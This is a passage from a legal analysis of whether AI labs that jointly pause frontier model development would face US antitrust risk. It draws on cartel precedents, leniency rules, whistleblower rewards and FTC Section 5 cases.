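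Appeals courts disagree about which sales count as affected commerce, even in ordinary cartel cases. In *United States v. Hayter Oil* (1995), about petrol prices in Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit counted all sales of the product during the conspiracy. In *United States v. SKW Metals* (1999), the Second Circuit counted only sales that the conspiracy had influenced. Under the Second Circuit's approach, a lab could exclude its sales from the weeks before the new model would have been ready. The guideline has a special rule for bidders who lose on purpose, and so may have sold nothing, but no rule for a product that a company holds back.

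### The smog case

The closest American precedent for a pause is a case about pollution controls on cars. In January 1969, ten days before President Johnson left office, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in Los Angeles. It claimed that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment. The companies ran a joint research programme, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on it without charge. They presented this as a way to solve the smog problem faster. The Department alleged that they had also agreed to install new equipment only on a common date.

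The complaint alleged that the carmakers delayed a simple device that feeds fumes from the crankcase back into the engine. In 1961, they allegedly agreed not to fit it outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a year earlier and some were willing. In 1964, they allegedly agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. After the state approved four devices from outside manufacturers, the carmakers fitted exhaust controls to their 1966 models.

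The Department had begun with a criminal investigation, and a federal grand jury in Los Angeles heard evidence for about eighteen months. Staff lawyers thought they could prove the conspiracy beyond reasonable doubt, according to an internal memorandum that a congressman published in 1971. The Department's leaders nevertheless chose a civil suit. The Nixon administration settled it in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties negotiate. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. They promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls, to stop exchanging confidential technical information about them, and to license their existing patents free of charge.

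Cities and members of Congress objected to the settlement and wanted a trial, because private claimants can use a judgment that the government wins at trial as evidence in their own suits. Claimants can't use a consent decree that a court enters before any testimony. Several states later sued the carmakers for damages without a government judgment to use as evidence.

The Department accused the carmakers of delaying a safety measure for more than a decade, largely in private, and of misleading a regulator about it. Its leaders would not prosecute them, so the Department seems unlikely to prosecute an open pause whose purpose is safety. The comparison is not quite fair, because violating the Sherman Act was only a misdemeanour in 1969. Congress made it a felony in 1974, and prosecutors today might well charge the carmakers for the same conduct. Still, the Department regarded an agreement to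 develop a technology more slowly as a restraint of trade, as the European Commission did when it fined German carmakers in 2021, and the labs could expect the same argument in a civil suit.

### The carmakers' deal with California

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted California's proposed emissions limits, which were stricter than those the first Trump administration was planning. The next month, the Antitrust Division opened a civil inquiry into whether the four had made an agreement with one another. Makan Delrahim, then head of the Division, defended the inquiry by arguing that a good aim does not excuse collusion. The carmakers' best defense was that each had dealt with the state rather than with the other carmakers. The Division closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action.

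John Elias, a career lawyer in the Division, told a House committee in June 2020 that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. Delrahim denied that politics played a part. If Elias is right, companies that restrain themselves more than the White House wants can attract an antitrust inquiry on weak evidence. AI labs that agree to a pause would be in a similar position. The Korea Times reported that Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in September.

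### New theories in front of juries

A criminal case against a pause would extend cartel law to a new kind of agreement. The Antitrust Division has tried a similar extension in labour markets. In 2016, it announced that it would prosecute employers who agreed to fix wages or not to hire one another's workers (no-poach agreements). It had previously brought only civil suits over such agreements.

Prosecutors won no antitrust convictions in their first four trials over wage-fixing and no-poach agreements. In April 2022, a Texas jury acquitted Neeraj Jindal, the former owner of a physical therapy staffing company, of fixing therapists' pay. A day later, a Colorado jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive of charges over no-poach agreements. In March 2023, a Maine jury acquitted four home care agency managers. A month later, a federal judge in Connecticut ended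 the trial of six aerospace managers before it reached the jury. He found that the companies had made so many exceptions to their hiring restrictions that they had not really stopped competing for engineers. The Justice Department won its first jury conviction in such a case in April 2025, against Eduardo Lopez, a Las Vegas home health executive who had fixed nurses' wages.

In the DaVita case, the judge accepted that a no-poach agreement could be a per se crime, but only if the defendants' purpose was to divide the market for workers. A similar jury instruction in a pause case would let jurors consider why the labs had stopped, even though the per se rule normally excludes justifications. The Connecticut ruling could help a lab whose pause covers only certain dangerous training runs and leaves it free to compete in everything else.

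The Lopez conviction shows that prosecutors can win on a fairly new theory if the agreement looks like ordinary price fixing. Agreements to limit production can also look like price fixing. In *United States v. Andreas* (2000), the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions of executives who had secretly divided up world sales of lysine, a feed additive, to raise its price. The Division appears never to have prosecuted competitors merely for agreeing to release a new product later.

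### Civil suits and the government as a customer

In a civil case, the Division must prove only that an unlawful agreement more likely than not existed, and it may rely on the rule of reason. Unlike a subscriber, it does not need to prove antitrust injury to stop a violation. It can also gather evidence much more easily than the September claimants, because it can demand documents and sworn testimony before filing suit.

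The usual remedy is an injunction. A court could forbid the labs from carrying out the pause, agreeing to another or exchanging training schedules, and could appoint a monitor. It would be less likely to order a lab to release a model, because each lab may lawfully hold back its own. A six-month pause would probably end before a trial began, and the Division would then have to show, under *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), a real danger that the labs would agree to another pause. But the Division might not need a judgment, because many boards would abandon a pause when they received its first formal demand for documents.

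The Division cannot impose civil fines under the Sherman Act, but it can sue for treble damages when a violation harms the United States as a buyer. In 2018, three South Korean companies agreed to pay about $154 million to settle such civil claims, in addition to criminal fines, for rigging bids to supply fuel to American military bases.

The government also buys AI models, but its damages from a pause could be small. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for a dollar for the first year. Damages for an overcharge on those deals would be too small to justify a lawsuit, even when trebled. The Defense Department's contracts are much larger. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. To recover damages on these contracts, the government would have to prove what a better model would have been worth to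 it during the months of delay.

### What the Division's leaders said in 2026

Gail Slater lost the top job at the Antitrust Division in February after clashes with Pam Bondi, then attorney general, according to CBS News' *Conservative tech critic seen as leading candidate to oversee DOJ's antitrust division*. Omeed Assefi, in effect her deputy, ran the Division until about June. Stanley Woodward, the Department's third-ranking official, then took over, according to PYMNTS's *Stanley Woodward Reportedly Assumes Leadership of DOJ Antitrust Division*.

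Assefi spoke before the September essay, when the issue was cooperation between companies rather than slowing development. Eichelberger (2026), in *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*, reports that in March he promised clearer guidance on collaborations between companies. On 16 April, he said that he wanted America to be a giant in AI, but that companies must not be "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he had been asked about joint efforts by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. He would not discuss that case, but said that the Division monitored such things and was open to "creative solutions".

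On 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay and the day before the subscribers sued, Woodward said that the administration was considering an update to its antitrust guidelines on cybersecurity, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", he added, but none had asked for one. By 7 October, however, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

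Updated cybersecurity guidelines would probably not cover a pause. The existing 2014 statement concerns technical information about threats, such as the signatures of malicious software. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, that statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Such guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it, although a court may find it persuasive. A lab seeking an answer about its own plan could request a business review letter.

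Woodward's general views on prosecution make criminal charges against a lab less likely. According to CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail*, he has often objected to prosecuting companies at all and has pressed for civil settlements instead. He also asked antitrust prosecutors for a memo explaining the difference between the per se rule and the rule of reason. A criminal case over an AI pause would rest on a novel theory, and a Department spokesperson told CBS News that Woodward "does not support new and novel theories of prosecution against companies or individuals".

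Woodward's views are less favorable to executives than to companies. The same spokesperson said he thinks that it is individuals who break the law and that prosecutors should prioritize them. In a case over a pause, those individuals would be the chief executives who negotiated it. The Division has also continued to charge companies under him. In May, when he already supervised it, he appeared at the announcement of criminal antitrust charges against four container manufacturers and seven executives.

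The White House may influence the decision to sue as much as the Division does. Woodward argued in September that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, had warned antitrust enforcers in March to be wary of intervening in AI because the labs leapfrog one another every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). That reason would no longer apply if the labs agreed to pause development.

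The Division's leadership could change again. The president's nominee to head it, Adam Candeub, is a critic of the technology industry who worked on a crackdown on social media companies in Trump's first term. His nomination reached the Senate floor on 24 September (Bublé, 2026, *Trump's Antitrust Pick Advances Amid Independence Worries*). Prosecutors have five years to bring charges, and for a conspiracy that period generally starts only when the conspiracy ends. Labs that paused together in 2027 could therefore face charges from the next administration.

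### Openness and a safety motive

Neither openness nor a good motive is a defence to a per se charge. Prosecutors can still consider both when deciding whether to bring one. *Professional Engineers* limits the justifications a court may weigh, but it does not require the Department to prosecute everyone who lacks a defence.

Openness probably protects the labs from prosecution more than their motive does. Prosecutors usually use evidence of secrecy, such as code names and deleted messages, to persuade jurors that the defendants knew they were doing wrong. They would lack that evidence against labs that published their agreement and sent the Division a copy. Those labs would also have given the Division a chance to object first, so a civil suit would seem the natural way to resolve a disagreement about the law.

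But openness makes it harder for the labs to claim ignorance, which is another of the manual's reasons for not prosecuting. Amodei's essay mentioned antitrust waivers, and the companies have since asked for an exemption. If the government refuses and the labs go ahead anyway, they could hardly claim to have been unaware of the antitrust risk, though they could still argue that the law is unsettled.

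Prosecutors have reason to be sceptical of a safety motive, since the carmakers of the 1950s also said that they were cooperating for the public good. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of a long history of industry collaborations that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The labs would be more convincing if the terms of the pause matched its stated purpose, for example if it started when a model failed a published test and ended when the developer fixed the problem. The pause would look like a cartel if it instead lasted until the slowest signatory had caught up.

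Criminal charges over a published pause of the first kind are very unlikely under the present leadership, and probably under its successors too. They become a serious possibility if the public agreement hides a private one, for example on subscription prices or on which lab serves which customers. The first lab to report the private agreement might then escape prosecution through leniency. Executives can also face criminal charges for obstructing a civil inquiry. A Texas jury acquitted Jindal of fixing wages but convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation.

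## Reporting the pause first to escape prosecution

A company that has joined a criminal cartel can escape prosecution by being the first member to confess. The Antitrust Division calls this leniency and has offered it to companies on roughly the present terms since 1993. A lab considering a joint pause might reasonably worry that a partner will seek leniency.

A lab that joined the pause could get leniency for reporting it first only if the pause were a crime. The Justice Department's *Leniency Policy* describes itself as tailored to price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation. The Department's Antitrust Division has apparently never prosecuted rivals merely for delaying a product, so a lab that reported a safety pause would have to persuade prosecutors that it had committed a new kind of crime.

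### How a lab would apply

The Justice Department's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual, sets out the steps for seeking leniency. The lab's lawyers first ask for a marker, which holds the lab's place in line while they investigate. They must name the lab and the product, and report some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation. No other member of the same conspiracy can get a marker in the meantime. Once the lab has provided enough information, the department's Antitrust Division gives it a conditional leniency letter. The final letter normally comes after the Division has finished prosecuting everyone else.

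To keep its leniency, the lab must confess as a company and cooperate throughout the investigation. It must also do its best to compensate the people it harmed, repair other damage and improve its compliance programme. It must not have forced anyone into the agreement, and it must clearly not have been the leader or originator. The last condition could be a problem for Anthropic if prosecutors traced a cartel back to Amodei's essay, although the Division has long read it to exclude only a sole ringleader.

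The protection for the lab's executives depends on when the lab reports the pause. If the Division has not begun an investigation and has heard nothing about the pause from any other source, the lab can apply for what the manual calls Type A leniency. The Division then charges neither the lab nor any current director, officer or employee who cooperates fully. For executives who negotiated the pause, avoiding prosecution may matter more than sparing their company a fine.

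Once an investigation has begun or someone else has told the Division about the agreement, a lab can get only Type B leniency. The lab must still be the first to qualify, and the Division must not yet have evidence likely to convict it. The Division also considers whether leniency would be unfair to others, given the lab's role and when it applied. If the lab qualifies, it escapes charges, but the Division decides whether to protect its executives too.

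### The 2022 changes

In April 2022 the Division changed the policy for the first time since 1993, according to Price and Burnham's *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility* (2022). It began to require companies to report promptly after discovering a violation, repair harm and improve compliance. JD Supra noted at the time that fewer companies had been coming forward for several years. Stricter conditions seemed unlikely to attract more of them. The Division has since signalled that it may revise the policy again, according to Wilts and Vasant's *US DOJ seeks to expand criminal antitrust initiatives* (2025). For now it keeps its own rules, which the Justice Department left unchanged when it adopted a common self-disclosure policy in March 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. DOJ Implements Uniform Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Framework* (2026).

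The duty to report promptly could defeat many applications over a pause. The Division's published guidance treats a company as having discovered a violation when its board or its lawyers first learn of it. In an ordinary cartel, sales managers may fix prices for years before either finds out. A lab's board and general counsel would probably approve a joint pause, so they would know its terms on the day the lab signed. A lab that took part for six months and then confessed would have to explain the delay. It could say that it had believed the pause was lawful, which may well be true, but prosecutors might not accept this.

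### The cap on damages

Leniency protects a company only from criminal charges. Its customers can still sue, and a confession makes their case much easier. Congress therefore passed the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA) in 2004 to limit what a successful leniency applicant pays in private suits. Congress made the act permanent in 2020.

A losing defendant ordinarily owes treble damages and is jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could collect the whole award from one lab. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on recovery*, an applicant with a leniency agreement pays only the actual damages "attributable to the commerce done by the applicant" in the affected goods or services. If two labs each cause their own customers $200 million of losses, the total award is $1.2 billion after trebling, but the lab that reported would pay at most $200 million.

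The lab must qualify for this protection separately from its leniency. It has to tell the claimants everything it knows, hand over relevant documents and make its people available for interviews and testimony. The judge in the civil case decides whether it has done enough. The lab must still pay any legal costs and interest that a court awards, which the cap in the U.S. Code does not cover. Under the Code's definition of a claimant, the cap also does not apply when a state sues over its own losses.

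The cap also depends on the applicant's commerce, which is as hard to measure here as for a criminal fine. If a court counted only sales of the delayed model, the cap would be close to zero. But ACPERA caps damages only for labs with a leniency agreement, so it does not limit them for the parties to a pause that the Division treats as a civil matter.

### When one lab gains by reporting the other

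Suppose two labs, A and B, secretly agree to pause for six months. (The numbers in this example are made up.) The pause is worth $300 million to each lab, because each can make its model safer without losing customers to the other. It costs each lab's customers $200 million. A convicted lab pays a fine of $1 billion. If neither lab reports the pause, there is a 10% chance that the Division discovers it and wins convictions against both labs, which then share $1.2 billion in damages.

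If both labs keep quiet, each gains $300 million from the pause and has a 10% chance of losing $1.6 billion, for an average gain of $140 million. If only A reports, the pause ends and A pays its own customers $200 million, while B pays the $1 billion fine and the remaining $1 billion of damages. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of being first, so each loses $1.1 billion on average.

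Whether A should report depends mostly on whether it expects B to report. Keeping quiet leaves A $340 million better off than reporting if B keeps quiet too, but $900 million worse off if B reports. The two options are equally good for A if it thinks there is a 27% chance that B will report. Above that, A should report first, even if it would prefer the pause to continue. If A trusted B completely to keep quiet, it would report only if it put the chance of discovery above 31%.

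The table shows how the answer changes with the circumstances. Amounts are A's average gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| Case | Neither reports | Only A reports | Only B reports | A should report if the chance that B will is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pause, 10% chance of discovery | +140 | −200 | −2,000 | 27% |
| Chance of discovery falls to 2% | +268 | −200 | −2,000 | 34% |
| Prosecutors would treat only one such pause in twenty as a crime | +292 | −10 | −100 | 87% |
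| Public pause with a secret price agreement | −300 | −400 | −4,000 | 5% |
| A wants to leave the secret pause anyway | −160 | −200 | −2,000 | 4% |

A low chance of prosecution reassures the labs, because B's confession is then unlikely to lead to a court case. They gain little reassurance from a low chance of discovery, since a confession would give prosecutors whatever investigators had missed. The third row assumes that neither lab pays anything if prosecutors decline the case, but in practice customers might sue, and A would have no cap on its damages. Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026) reports that the Division's criminal enforcement chief, Daniel Glad, said the Division had opened nearly 100 criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, but that figure is weak evidence of whether it would prosecute a safety pause.

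In the fourth case, the labs announce their pause but also secretly agree on subscription prices. The price agreement earns each lab another $200 million and doubles the fines and the customers' losses. The chance of discovery rises to 25%, since a public pause would attract investigators. Each lab then has to fear even a small chance that the other will report. The Division would also immediately recognise the price agreement as the kind of crime it wrote the policy for.

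A lab that already wants to leave the pause gives up nothing by ending it. If it left without reporting, it would remain liable for what it had already done. Reporting costs only slightly more on average and removes the risk of a much larger loss. The lab might also want a competitor to face a $2 billion bill, a motive the table doesn't include. But labs must report promptly, so a lab can't safely benefit from a pause for months and report it only when it becomes inconvenient.

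The calculation is different if the labs have published the pause's terms in full, because A then has nothing secret to report. Type A leniency is probably unavailable, because the Division will have learned of the agreement from the announcement or the newspapers. Type B is useful only if prosecutors think the pause is a crime but lack the evidence to convict A, which is unlikely when A has signed a public document. If the Division treats the matter as civil, A gives up a pause worth $300 million and receives neither immunity nor a cap on damages. Customers could also quote A's confession in court.

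### Does leniency make a pause unstable?

One could argue from the first row of the table that leniency makes any joint pause unstable, because each lab must trust the others not to report it and knows that they have the same worry about it. The risk that someone reports grows with the number of signatories. If each of three partners has an independent 10% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is about 27%.

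We think this argument is right about secret agreements but mostly wrong about public ones. A lab that reports a public pause gains little, and it would have to admit publicly that its safety policy was a crime. It might also expose itself to authorities that US leniency does not bind, including those in the EU and the UK, which run their own leniency programmes. A lab that has changed its mind about a public pause would do better to leave openly and cite legal advice as its reason.

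Still, labs that intend to publish everything may have private conversations that go beyond the published terms. An engineer might tell a friend at another lab when the next training run will start, or two executives might informally agree to delay a product that the pause does not cover. If one lab's lawyers later find messages like these, they will have to consider whether the other lab's lawyers have found them too and might report first. Leniency can then break the trust that the lawful part of the pause depends on.

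The best-known evidence that leniency works comes from the economist Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, Miller studied all the cartels that the Division exposed in court filings from 1985 to 2005 and compared the number of discoveries before and after the policy of August 1993.

Miller reasoned that if leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries of existing cartels should jump at first. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find. The data showed roughly this pattern. Miller fitted a mathematical model to the data and estimated that leniency had reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate at which the Division detected them by 62%.

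These effects are large, but they depend on the model's assumptions about undetected cartels. They also concern agreements that members had to hide, so a confession gave prosecutors information they lacked. If labs announced a pause publicly, prosecutors would already know about it. The deterrent effect might not carry over either, because a lab that fears a catastrophe has a motive that price fixers did not have. Miller's study supports the worry about secret side agreements, but it gives little reason to expect that leniency would break up a published pause.

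### Employees who report

Labs must also consider that their own staff may report the pause. An employee who took part can apply for individual leniency before an investigation begins, on much the same terms as a company, except those on restitution and compliance. Since July 2025, the Division has also offered informers up to 30% of the criminal fine, under a programme that the Justice Department announced that month with the US Postal Service. The recovery must be at least $1 million, and the usual minimum reward is 15%, according to Foley & Lardner's *Department Of Justice Launches Program To Reward Antitrust Whistleblowers* (2025). On the $1 billion fine in the example, the reward would be between $150 million and $300 million.

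The Division paid its first reward, of $1 million, on 29 January 2026, and does not seem to have announced another since. The informer had reported bid rigging on an online auction site for used cars. According to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, the site's owner, EBLOCK, agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine. Arnold & Porter's *Check Is in the Mail* (2026) quotes the Department as seeing a "frenzy" of potential whistleblowers since the programme began.

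The Postal Service funds the rewards for informers, so the crime must have affected the Postal Service, its revenues or its property. In the EBLOCK case, it was enough that the conspirators had sent documents by post. Routine mailings can satisfy the condition, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). AI labs conduct most of their business online, but an informer's lawyer would look for a contract or invoice sent by post. A public pause would rarely produce a reward, because the informer must provide original information and the government must collect a criminal fine or a similar recovery.

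If the agreement is secret, the rewards also create a second race to report it, between a lab and its staff. A Division official said in March 2026 that the programme complements leniency and does not replace it, Koenig (2026) reported in *New Whistleblower Program Adds 'Bit More Stick,' DOJ Says*. But a lab can lose Type A leniency if an employee reports first, since the Division will have heard of the agreement from another source. An employee who was involved in the agreement also takes a risk, because reporting through the whistleblower hotline gives him none of leniency's protection, as Crowell & Moring's *Antitrust Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program* points out.

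Congress passed the *Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2019* (2020) to protect informers' jobs. A lab may not fire, demote, threaten or harass employees or contractors because they reported a suspected antitrust crime to a supervisor or the federal government, including members of Congress. The Act does not protect anyone who planned or started the violation. According to PolicyRisk, an employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the Department has not decided within 180 days of the complaint.

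The Act does not cover violations that are only civil under the U.S. Code. An employee who reasonably believed that a pause was criminal should still be protected if prosecutors later disagreed. But an employee who complained about a published pause that everyone regarded as a civil matter would have a weaker claim, and might have to rely on state employment law.

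## Action by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act earlier than any other US challenger. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which only the FTC enforces, forbids "unfair methods of competition". The FTC can use it against a lab that proposed a joint pause, even if every rival refused. The agency can't prosecute labs or win damages for their customers.

### What Section 5 adds to the Sherman Act

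Any agreement that violates the Sherman Act also violates Section 5. The Commission can also challenge conduct that the Sherman Act doesn't reach, which is called a standalone claim. It has changed its position on how far these claims should extend. In 2015 it promised to judge them by something close to the rule of reason. It withdrew that promise in 2021, and in November 2022, under Lina Khan, it adopted a much broader policy statement.

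Under the 2022 statement, conduct is unfair if it goes beyond competition on the merits, for example because it is coercive, collusive or deceptive, and tends to harm competitive conditions. Strong evidence on one condition can make up for weaker evidence on the other, and the Commission need not define a market or prove that any harm occurred. A company must prove any justification it offers, and the Commission refuses to decide the matter by adding up harms and benefits. The statement lists invitations to collude as an example of unfair conduct. Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, does not appear to have withdrawn the statement, but it does not bind him or any court.

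Two appeals courts have limited standalone claims. In *Boise Cascade v. FTC* (1980), southern plywood makers charged for freight as if their wood had come from the Pacific Northwest. The Commission had not proved that they agreed to do so, and the Ninth Circuit held that, without an overt agreement, the Commission had to show that the practice actually fixed or stabilised prices.

The second decision, *E.I. du Pont v. FTC* (1984), is usually called *Ethyl* after another company in the case. Four makers of lead additives for petrol gave customers early notice of price rises, and some promised each customer the lowest price they gave anyone. The Commission thought these practices made it easier for the companies to match each other's prices. The Second Circuit ruled against the Commission because, without an agreement among the companies, it needed evidence that they had an anticompetitive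 purpose or no legitimate business reason for the practices. The court wrote that companies should have "an inkling as to what they can lawfully do".

Both decisions protect labs that slow down at the same time without agreeing to do so. A lab that delays a model because it failed a test has the kind of independent reason that the court accepted in *Ethyl*. The decisions give little protection to labs that have signed a pause, because the Commission could then rely on Section 1. It is less clear how they apply to a proposal that nobody accepts.

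### How a case runs

FTC staff begin by demanding documents and testimony, usually through a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. If the commissioners then vote that they have reason to believe a company is breaking the law, they can issue an administrative complaint. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and writes a first decision. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, often the same people who voted to bring the case.

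A company that loses before the commissioners can appeal to a federal appeals court. It may choose the court for any region where it does business, so a lab could pick the Ninth Circuit to rely on *Boise Cascade* or the Second Circuit to rely on *Ethyl*. The judges must accept the Commission's factual findings if the evidence supports them. But in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, which makes it harder for the Commission to win on a broad reading of "unfair".

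This process can take years, longer than a six-month pause. The Commission can instead ask a federal district court for an injunction, and most companies settle before a judgment in either proceeding. The Act generally doesn't cover genuine non-profits, so the Commission might have trouble getting an order against an evaluator such as METR, even if it could get one against the labs that METR evaluates.

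### A chief executive who proposes a slowdown

The FTC has brought invitation-to-collude cases under Section 5 even when the invitation was public and the rival did not take it up.

In 2004 the head of Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a conference call how his company would end a price war with News America, its only competitor. Valassis would stop offering lower prices to News America's existing customers if News America stopped pursuing Valassis's customers. He added that he expected evidence of News America's intentions soon. News America did not accept the offer, but Valassis settled with the FTC in 2006 and promised not to make such offers again. The Commission accepted that companies have good reasons to discuss strategy with investors, but objected that Valassis had given details that, in its view, investors did not need and the company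 would not normally have disclosed.

U-Haul, which rents out moving trucks, settled a similar case in 2010. Its chairman had said on an investor call that U-Haul would hold its higher prices for a while to see whether its competitor Budget followed. He had also told his managers to contact Budget privately. Because the companies settled these cases, no appeals court has ruled on whether a rejected invitation violates Section 5. In the Ninth Circuit, a lab could argue under *Boise Cascade* that an invitation nobody accepted had no effect on the market. The FTC would answer that *Boise Cascade* concerned firms that each set their own prices, whereas an invitation's only purpose is to obtain an agreement.

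A case over Amodei's essay would start with his proposal that rivals coordinate limits on the rate of AI progress without giving up commercial advantage. Publishing the proposal would not excuse him, just as publication did not excuse Valassis. The Commission would not have to prove that his rivals' replies amounted to acceptance, which is the hardest part of the subscribers' case.

The defence would be that Amodei was also writing for the government and the public. He asked officials for an antitrust waiver, and the *Noerr* doctrine protects companies that ask for changes in the law. The essay was plainly an argument about policy, and it contained no offer precise enough for a rival to accept. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also publicly criticised the essay, which is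 some evidence that people outside the four companies read it as a proposal about regulation.

The defence is considerably stronger for the essay alone. The Commission objected that Valassis had given details useful only to News America, whereas legislators could use nearly everything in Amodei's essay. The result would be different if a chief executive announced that his company would hold its next model until June provided that OpenAI and Google held theirs, because those companies need the date and legislators don't. The Anthropic Institute's statement in June, that it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same, is conditional, like the Valassis offer, but too vague to act on. The same message sent privately would be riskier than either, because its author could not say that he was addressing the public.

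An oil case suggests that Ferguson's Commission might be reluctant to punish public advocacy. In 2024, the FTC accused Scott Sheffield, the former head of Pioneer Natural Resources, of publicly and privately urging American oil producers to limit output. It allowed Exxon to buy Pioneer only if Exxon kept him off its board. Under Ferguson, the Commission cancelled that ban in July 2025 because it thought the complaint had not described a violation of merger law. It didn't decide whether Sheffield's statements were invitations to collude, so the case offers AI labs only limited reassurance.

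### Dentists and lawyers with good causes

Labs that agreed to a pause would probably tell the FTC they were protecting the public. Two groups of professionals made that argument against the Commission in the 1980s, and the Supreme Court rejected it both times.

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send patients' x-rays to dental insurers, which used them to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the x-rays and refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court saw this as a claim that better-informed buyers would make dangerous choices, and rejected it for the same reason as in *Professional Engineers*. It also found that the dentists had not proved the danger.

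In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason rather than the per se rule. It did not require a detailed study of the market, because the dentists had succeeded in withholding x-rays from insurers in two Indiana towns. The FTC could try to avoid a market study in a case against a joint pause by showing that customers wanted a finished model and that the labs had agreed to withhold it. This would be harder if the labs had stopped training before the model existed.

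The FTC also brought a case against the Washington lawyers who refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, and they wanted $35. The city agreed to raise their fees within about two weeks. An administrative law judge recommended dismissing the complaint because he thought the boycott had done no harm. An appeals court wanted the Commission to prove that the lawyers had market power, since a boycott is partly political expression. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers*, the Supreme Court instead applied the per se rule, which requires no proof of market power. The Court was willing to assume that higher fees would give poor defendants better lawyers, but held that this did not make the boycott lawful.

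The labs could try to distinguish themselves from the Washington lawyers by relying on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Court protected black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. The Court later explained that the lawyers were different because they wanted to be paid more. The labs would find it hard to rely on *Claiborne*, particularly after Amodei's remark about commercial advantage. A lab that loses money by pausing may seem closer to the residents, but the residents were customers, while the labs sell in the market they would be restraining. A pause could also benefit the labs by sparing each the cost of keeping up with the others.

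### The advertising agencies and "brand safety"

The FTC's most relevant recent case concerns advertising, not AI. Advertising agencies buy advertising space for their clients and try to keep the advertisements away from material such as pornography or terrorist propaganda, which they call brand safety. On 15 April 2026, the FTC and eight states sued Dentsu, WPP Media and Publicis in a federal court in Texas for agreeing on common brand-safety standards.

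According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026), the six largest agencies, which handled about 52% of US media billings in 2023, began working together on such standards in 2018 through trade bodies. In June 2022 one of those bodies added misinformation to its list of unsuitable content. Conservative sites then lost advertising, and the agencies' clients could no longer choose between different standards.

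The Commission treated safety as something the agencies should have competed on. Its lawyers emphasized the industry's own statements, including a trade-association executive's remark that agencies "have to put competition aside" on safety. One document praised members who "collaborate not compete on safety". The complaint also cites *Professional Engineers* for the point that a social goal does not excuse collusion.

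The FTC could make a similar complaint about a pause. It could argue that, without the agreement, labs would compete to find the best balance between speed and safety, and a cautious business customer might choose the more careful lab. The FTC argued that each agency "could rest assured that its competitors would impose the same tradeoffs", and a pause agreement is meant to give each lab the same assurance.

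The comparison has limits. The complaint begins with free speech and the treatment of conservative publishers, which have been priorities for Ferguson but would not be affected by a pause. All three agencies settled on the day the FTC sued, without admitting anything, so no judge tested the argument. Both counts also allege a violation of Section 1, so the case is weak evidence of how Ferguson's Commission would use a standalone claim.

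The FTC's case against the ad agencies shows that the Commission will sue over an arrangement that has apparently ended. The main trade body had dissolved in August 2024, twenty months before the complaint, but the FTC argued that the agencies could easily revive the agreement. Labs that abandoned a pause as soon as trouble arose could face the same argument. Havas settled in June, the last of the six groups to do so, according to MediaPost's *FTC* (2026).

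Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites* reports that the Commission, which normally has five members, had only two when it decided to sue. Ferguson cast the only vote because the other member, Mark Meador, was recused. Ferguson's personal opinion of a joint pause therefore matters more than a chairman's usually would.

### What the Commission can order

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) gives an idea of what labs might have to accept in a settlement. For ten years, Dentsu may not agree with other agencies to restrict business with publishers because of their news or political content. For five years, it must file compliance reports and employ a monitor approved by FTC staff. The monitor has full access to Dentsu's staff and information.

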